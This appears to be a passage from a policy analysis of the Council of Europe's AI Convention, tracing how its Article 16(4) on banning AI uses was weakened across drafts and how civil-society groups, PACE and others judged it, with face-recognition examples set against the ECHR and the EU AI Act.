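Once the Convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee how states apply it, discuss questions of interpretation and consider amendments. Access to the Conference could matter to groups that still want bans. The Conference did not yet exist in June 2026 because too few states had ratified the Convention. Hoxtell notes that the treaty lets the Parties set the Conference's rules of procedure, so the first states to ratify will have the most influence over what outsiders can see and do.

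Until then, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which replaced the CAI on 1 January 2026, looks after the Convention. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), civil-society organisations can attend as observers and CINGO as a participant, but none of them can vote. The committee is again asked to strengthen "meaningful engagement" with civil society only "where relevant".

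Hoxtell expected the CAI's observers to keep their status permanently, but they had to request admission to the new committee, CDNET. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026) on CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, 24 of them regained observer status through a written procedure. The Council of Europe's *Civil Society* page now lists 34 observers, including AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, CAIDP, Homo Digitalis and Global Partners Digital. The list does not include Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, which had both signed the letter to Schneider, or Access Now and BEUC. The page does not show whether these four groups applied.

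Türkiye opposed one application for admission, from the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), and on 16 April the committee decided in line with this objection. The Netherlands had the matter reopened the next day. Delegations could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed that decision until 8 June. INACH is not among the 34 observers on the list.

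## What does Article 16(4) require, and how did the groups judge it?

Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether it needs a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not list any such uses or require a ban. Amnesty International called this approach "inadequate" in April 2024, while CAIDP supported the treaty despite its lack of bans. Few groups commented on the clause itself after adoption. The Convention was not yet in force in June 2026, so no government had been required to make the assessment.

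### How the wording changed

CAHAI's final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), adopted in December 2021, recommended only that the treaty provide for the "possibility" of a ban or moratorium on AI systems with an unacceptable risk. CAHAI never recommended that the treaty itself ban anything. Even for its two examples, some biometric systems and social scoring, it allowed for legitimate exceptions. CAHAI said a state should consider a ban only if it had identified the risk "on an objective basis" and found no equally efficient way to reduce it, and should be able to lift the ban if the risk fell.

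The Chair went further in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), dated 30 June. Article 13 kept CAHAI's possible bans, and Article 14 added the list of practices that "shall be banned". The draft did not allow reservations, which let a state exempt itself from part of a treaty, so every Party would have had to accept the list. Each Party would also have needed an independent supervisory authority and efficient procedures for imposing bans.

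The biometric ban was probably too broad to survive unchanged. The wider of its two readings would have stopped police from using software to match a fingerprint from a burglary against their records, since that also uses biometrics to identify someone.

The written comments that the Council of Europe compiled that September are a small sample of government opinion, because only seven member states and Japan sent any. Malta, Sweden and Japan objected to the list. Japan also had doubts about Article 13, so it was uneasy even about requiring states to make bans possible. Switzerland wanted the treaty to regulate AI's harmful effects rather than the technology itself where possible, and to give states as much leeway as possible in designing their national mechanisms. But the Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission welcomed the ban on social scoring.

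The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January, dropped the list after about six months. It required each Party only to "provide for the possibility of imposing" a ban where its own authorities thought one appropriate and necessary. The Chair also removed the objective test and the independent review procedures.

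In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) used a firmer verb and would have required a Party to "put in place mechanisms" for a ban, a moratorium "or other appropriate measures". The last phrase was new, and it let a government choose something milder than a ban. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed. The Council of Europe's draft of 18 December (2023) kept the wording but put the whole article in square brackets, which usually mean that negotiators have not agreed on a text.

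The wording was weakened for the last time between that draft and 20 March 2024, when the Committee of Ministers sent the finished text to PACE (2024) for its opinion. "Put in place mechanisms for" became "assess the need for". The drafts do not record who asked for the change. It happened while the talks were stuck on scope, in the same months as the groups' open letter, which left out bans.

| Date | Text | What each Party must do | Who judges the use | Uses named |
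|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | CAHAI's paper | Provide for the possibility of a ban | Risk classification on an objective basis | Some biometrics and social scoring, as examples |
| June 2022 | Zero draft | Ban the listed practices and make other bans possible | The treaty itself for listed practices; a common risk method for others | Biometrics used by public authorities; social scoring |
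| January 2023 | Revised zero draft | Provide for the possibility of a ban | The competent domestic authority | None |
| July and December 2023 | Working drafts | Put in place mechanisms for a ban or other measures | Not stated | None |
| May 2024 | Final text | Assess the need for a ban or other measures | The Party | None |

The final clause is weaker even than the groups' own reduced request of July 2023.

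### What the final clause requires

Article 16(4) requires each Party to the convention to assess whether to ban, suspend or take other measures on certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each Party therefore decides for itself whether a use is incompatible. If a government considers live face recognition in railway stations compatible with human rights, for example, Article 16(4) requires nothing more. If it considers the practice incompatible, it must make the assessment, but it may decide against a ban and choose another measure, such as requiring a court order for each search. The clause sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require the government to publish it.

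The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that each Party decides whether a use is incompatible and whether a ban is needed.

This makes the clause rather odd, because it applies only to a government that has already condemned the practice. Article 4 separately requires Parties to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human-rights obligations, so a government that thought station cameras violated those obligations would have to act even without Article 16(4). The clause adds a duty to consider a ban. The explanatory report makes it harder for that government to do nothing by warning that such uses could pose "excessive risks" unless the state prohibits, limits or otherwise regulates them.

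The same report also says that states should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, and that they may first look for ways to reduce the risk. They should review any ban and be able to reverse it. These conditions come from CAHAI's paper, but the drafters left out its requirement of an objective basis. They did note the importance of public consultation, which campaigners can cite when they ask to be heard.

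The clause also covers only "uses". CAHAI had suggested that states should be able to ban research on some systems, and the zero draft required procedures for banning their design and development. Under the final wording, a Party does not have to consider whether to stop a company from developing a surveillance system or selling it abroad.

The rest of the treaty limits a government's freedom a little. Under Article 16, it must identify, document and reduce the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. Within two years of joining, it must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the Convention to public authorities and companies. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations. Article 22 lets any Party give people more protection than the treaty requires, so a government that wants a ban can still adopt one.

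### The same camera in three hands

If the police run the station camera to find wanted criminals, the Convention applies in full. The state must assess and reduce the risks, protect privacy, provide oversight and let people complain. It has to stop the scanning only if it concludes that its human-rights obligations require it to.

European states have stricter obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Russian authorities fined him for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration. The Strasbourg court accepted that police had used face recognition to identify him from images posted online and then to find him in the metro. It unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. It held that police use of this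 technology requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use requires a particularly strong justification.

The judgment partly settles the question that Article 16(4) leaves to governments. A European Party could hardly claim in good faith that live face recognition is an acceptable way to catch peaceful protesters. But the court did not ban the technology, and a state could still argue that using it to find violent criminals on a watchlist, under a precise law and independent supervision, meets the test.

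Parties outside Europe are not subject to the Strasbourg court, and in a federal country the Convention may not apply to local police. Article 33 lets a federal state apply the treaty to its central government and only encourage its constituent states to follow. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) called this a loophole. It cited the New York police's use of face recognition to identify and locate Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. If the United States ratified the treaty and relied on Article 33, it might only have to recommend the treaty's rules to the authorities responsible for that police force.

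If an intelligence service runs the camera to protect national security, a Party need not apply the AI Convention at all, including Article 16(4). The Council of Europe's explanatory report extends this exemption to anyone doing such work, so it would also cover a private contractor. The European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent exemption. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined British intelligence's mass interception of communications and found the safeguards inadequate, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. A service that scanned faces in secret could expect similar scrutiny.

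Suppose a football club scans spectators at its stadium to keep out known hooligans. If it does so on behalf of the police, the rules for public authorities apply. If it acts for itself, the rules depend on the declaration its government made under Article 3. If the government chose to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies, Article 16(4) would also cover the club's scanning. If it chose "other appropriate measures", it could rely on a voluntary code for football clubs and never assess whether a ban was needed.

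The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people from violations of their rights by private parties, as the ICJ pointed out in the Council of Europe's 2022 compilation. So although the Convention does not bind the club directly, spectators could complain that their government had failed to regulate it.

### The verdicts

Amnesty sent its recommendations on 11 April 2024, five weeks before the ministers adopted the treaty. It objected that the draft left each state to assess the need for a ban even where a technology was "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". Amnesty International wanted the treaty to ban:

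- facial recognition in public
- social scoring
- predictive policing
- sorting people by biometric traits
- emotion recognition
- risk-assessment and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers

It called for a ban on companies and governments developing, producing, selling, exporting or using remote biometric surveillance that leads to mass and discriminatory monitoring.

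This list was longer than the zero draft's, and it came after the negotiators had finished. Amnesty cited the UN human-rights office in support. In a November 2023 letter to the EU, the office had backed bans on emotion recognition and on tools that predict individual crimes. But for remote biometric recognition in public spaces, Amnesty relied, as the ICJ did, on a 2021 UN report that asked only for a moratorium. Amnesty's case for a permanent ban had to rest on its own research and on the argument that better software would not solve the problem of mass surveillance.

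PACE was friendlier and "warmly" welcomed the completed draft in April 2024, but it proposed a stronger clause requiring states to limit or ban uses incompatible with human rights. Each government would still have judged compatibility for itself. Once it found a use incompatible, though, it would have had to act rather than only assess what to do. This would have closed the oddest gap in the text while barely reducing national discretion, but the ministers did not adopt it.

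The groups published little about Article 16(4) after the treaty was adopted. ECNL's June 2024 article, which EDRi republished in July, condemned the treaty's exemptions and vague wording but did not mention the clause. Global Partners Digital regretted the absence of red lines. The groups may have considered the exemptions more urgent, since even a strict ban would not have applied to an intelligence service that the treaty exempted.

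CAIDP, by contrast, supported the finished treaty and encouraged governments to join, despite its earlier demands and protests. This position makes sense if a weak binding treaty is better than none and may improve later. Amnesty's criticism has more force if governments use a weak treaty as proof that they have dealt with the problem, which could happen in some countries and not in others.

### The case for leaving bans out

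The negotiators wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. CAHAI had recommended this in its 2021 paper, arguing that AI companies and researchers work across borders and need common rules. The explanatory report adds that each Party is "best placed" to make regulatory choices that suit its legal, political and cultural situation.

Bans on specific practices can keep states from joining a treaty. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine forbids the creation of human embryos for research, which British law allows under licence, and the United Kingdom has never signed it. A ban on live face recognition might have had the same effect, since British police already use the technology in the street. But the Oviedo Convention also shows that states can agree on specific bans, and that the Council of Europe doesn't always put wide membership first.

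The Council of Europe has a precedent for adding bans later. In 1998 it opened a separate protocol, an additional treaty, that forbids human cloning. The AI Convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" to supplement the treaty, and the Conference of the Parties can consider additions and amendments. A protocol on biometric surveillance could work in the same way, but it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the governments that most need a ban would probably stay out.

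EU governments had less reason to push for bans because they already had some in the AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from using live remote face recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow each use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The three-hour search for an abducted child discussed earlier could therefore be lawful, but permanent surveillance of a city would not be.

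The AI Act also has large gaps. It excludes national security, and its ban on live recognition covers only law enforcement, so the football club could still scan its spectators subject to other rules, including data-protection law. However, the Act weakens the objection that a list of bans soon becomes outdated, because the version adopted in 2024 requires the European Commission, once a year, to "assess the need" to amend the list of prohibited practices. Article 16(4) uses the same words, but the EU assesses what to add to an existing list, whereas a Party to the Convention may have no bans before its assessment and none after it.

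The AI Act is also a poor substitute for a ban in the Convention for people outside the EU. Such a ban would have changed little for a traveller in Vienna, where EU law already applies, but it could have changed a great deal for one in London if the United Kingdom had still joined.

### The wait for ratifications

By the middle of 2026, leaving bans out of the Convention had attracted more signatures than ratifications. The United States had signed on the opening day, but only the EU had ratified. The four ratifications still needed will probably have to come from outside the EU, because the EU signed on behalf of the Union and none of its member states was among the first ten signatories. The Convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification.

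The European Commission (2025) had proposed EU ratification in June 2025. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the Union would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. Ratification therefore created no new EU ban on face recognition. The EU can cite the AI Act's prohibitions in its first report on how it applies the Convention, while most other signatories will have to decide whether to adopt any prohibitions.
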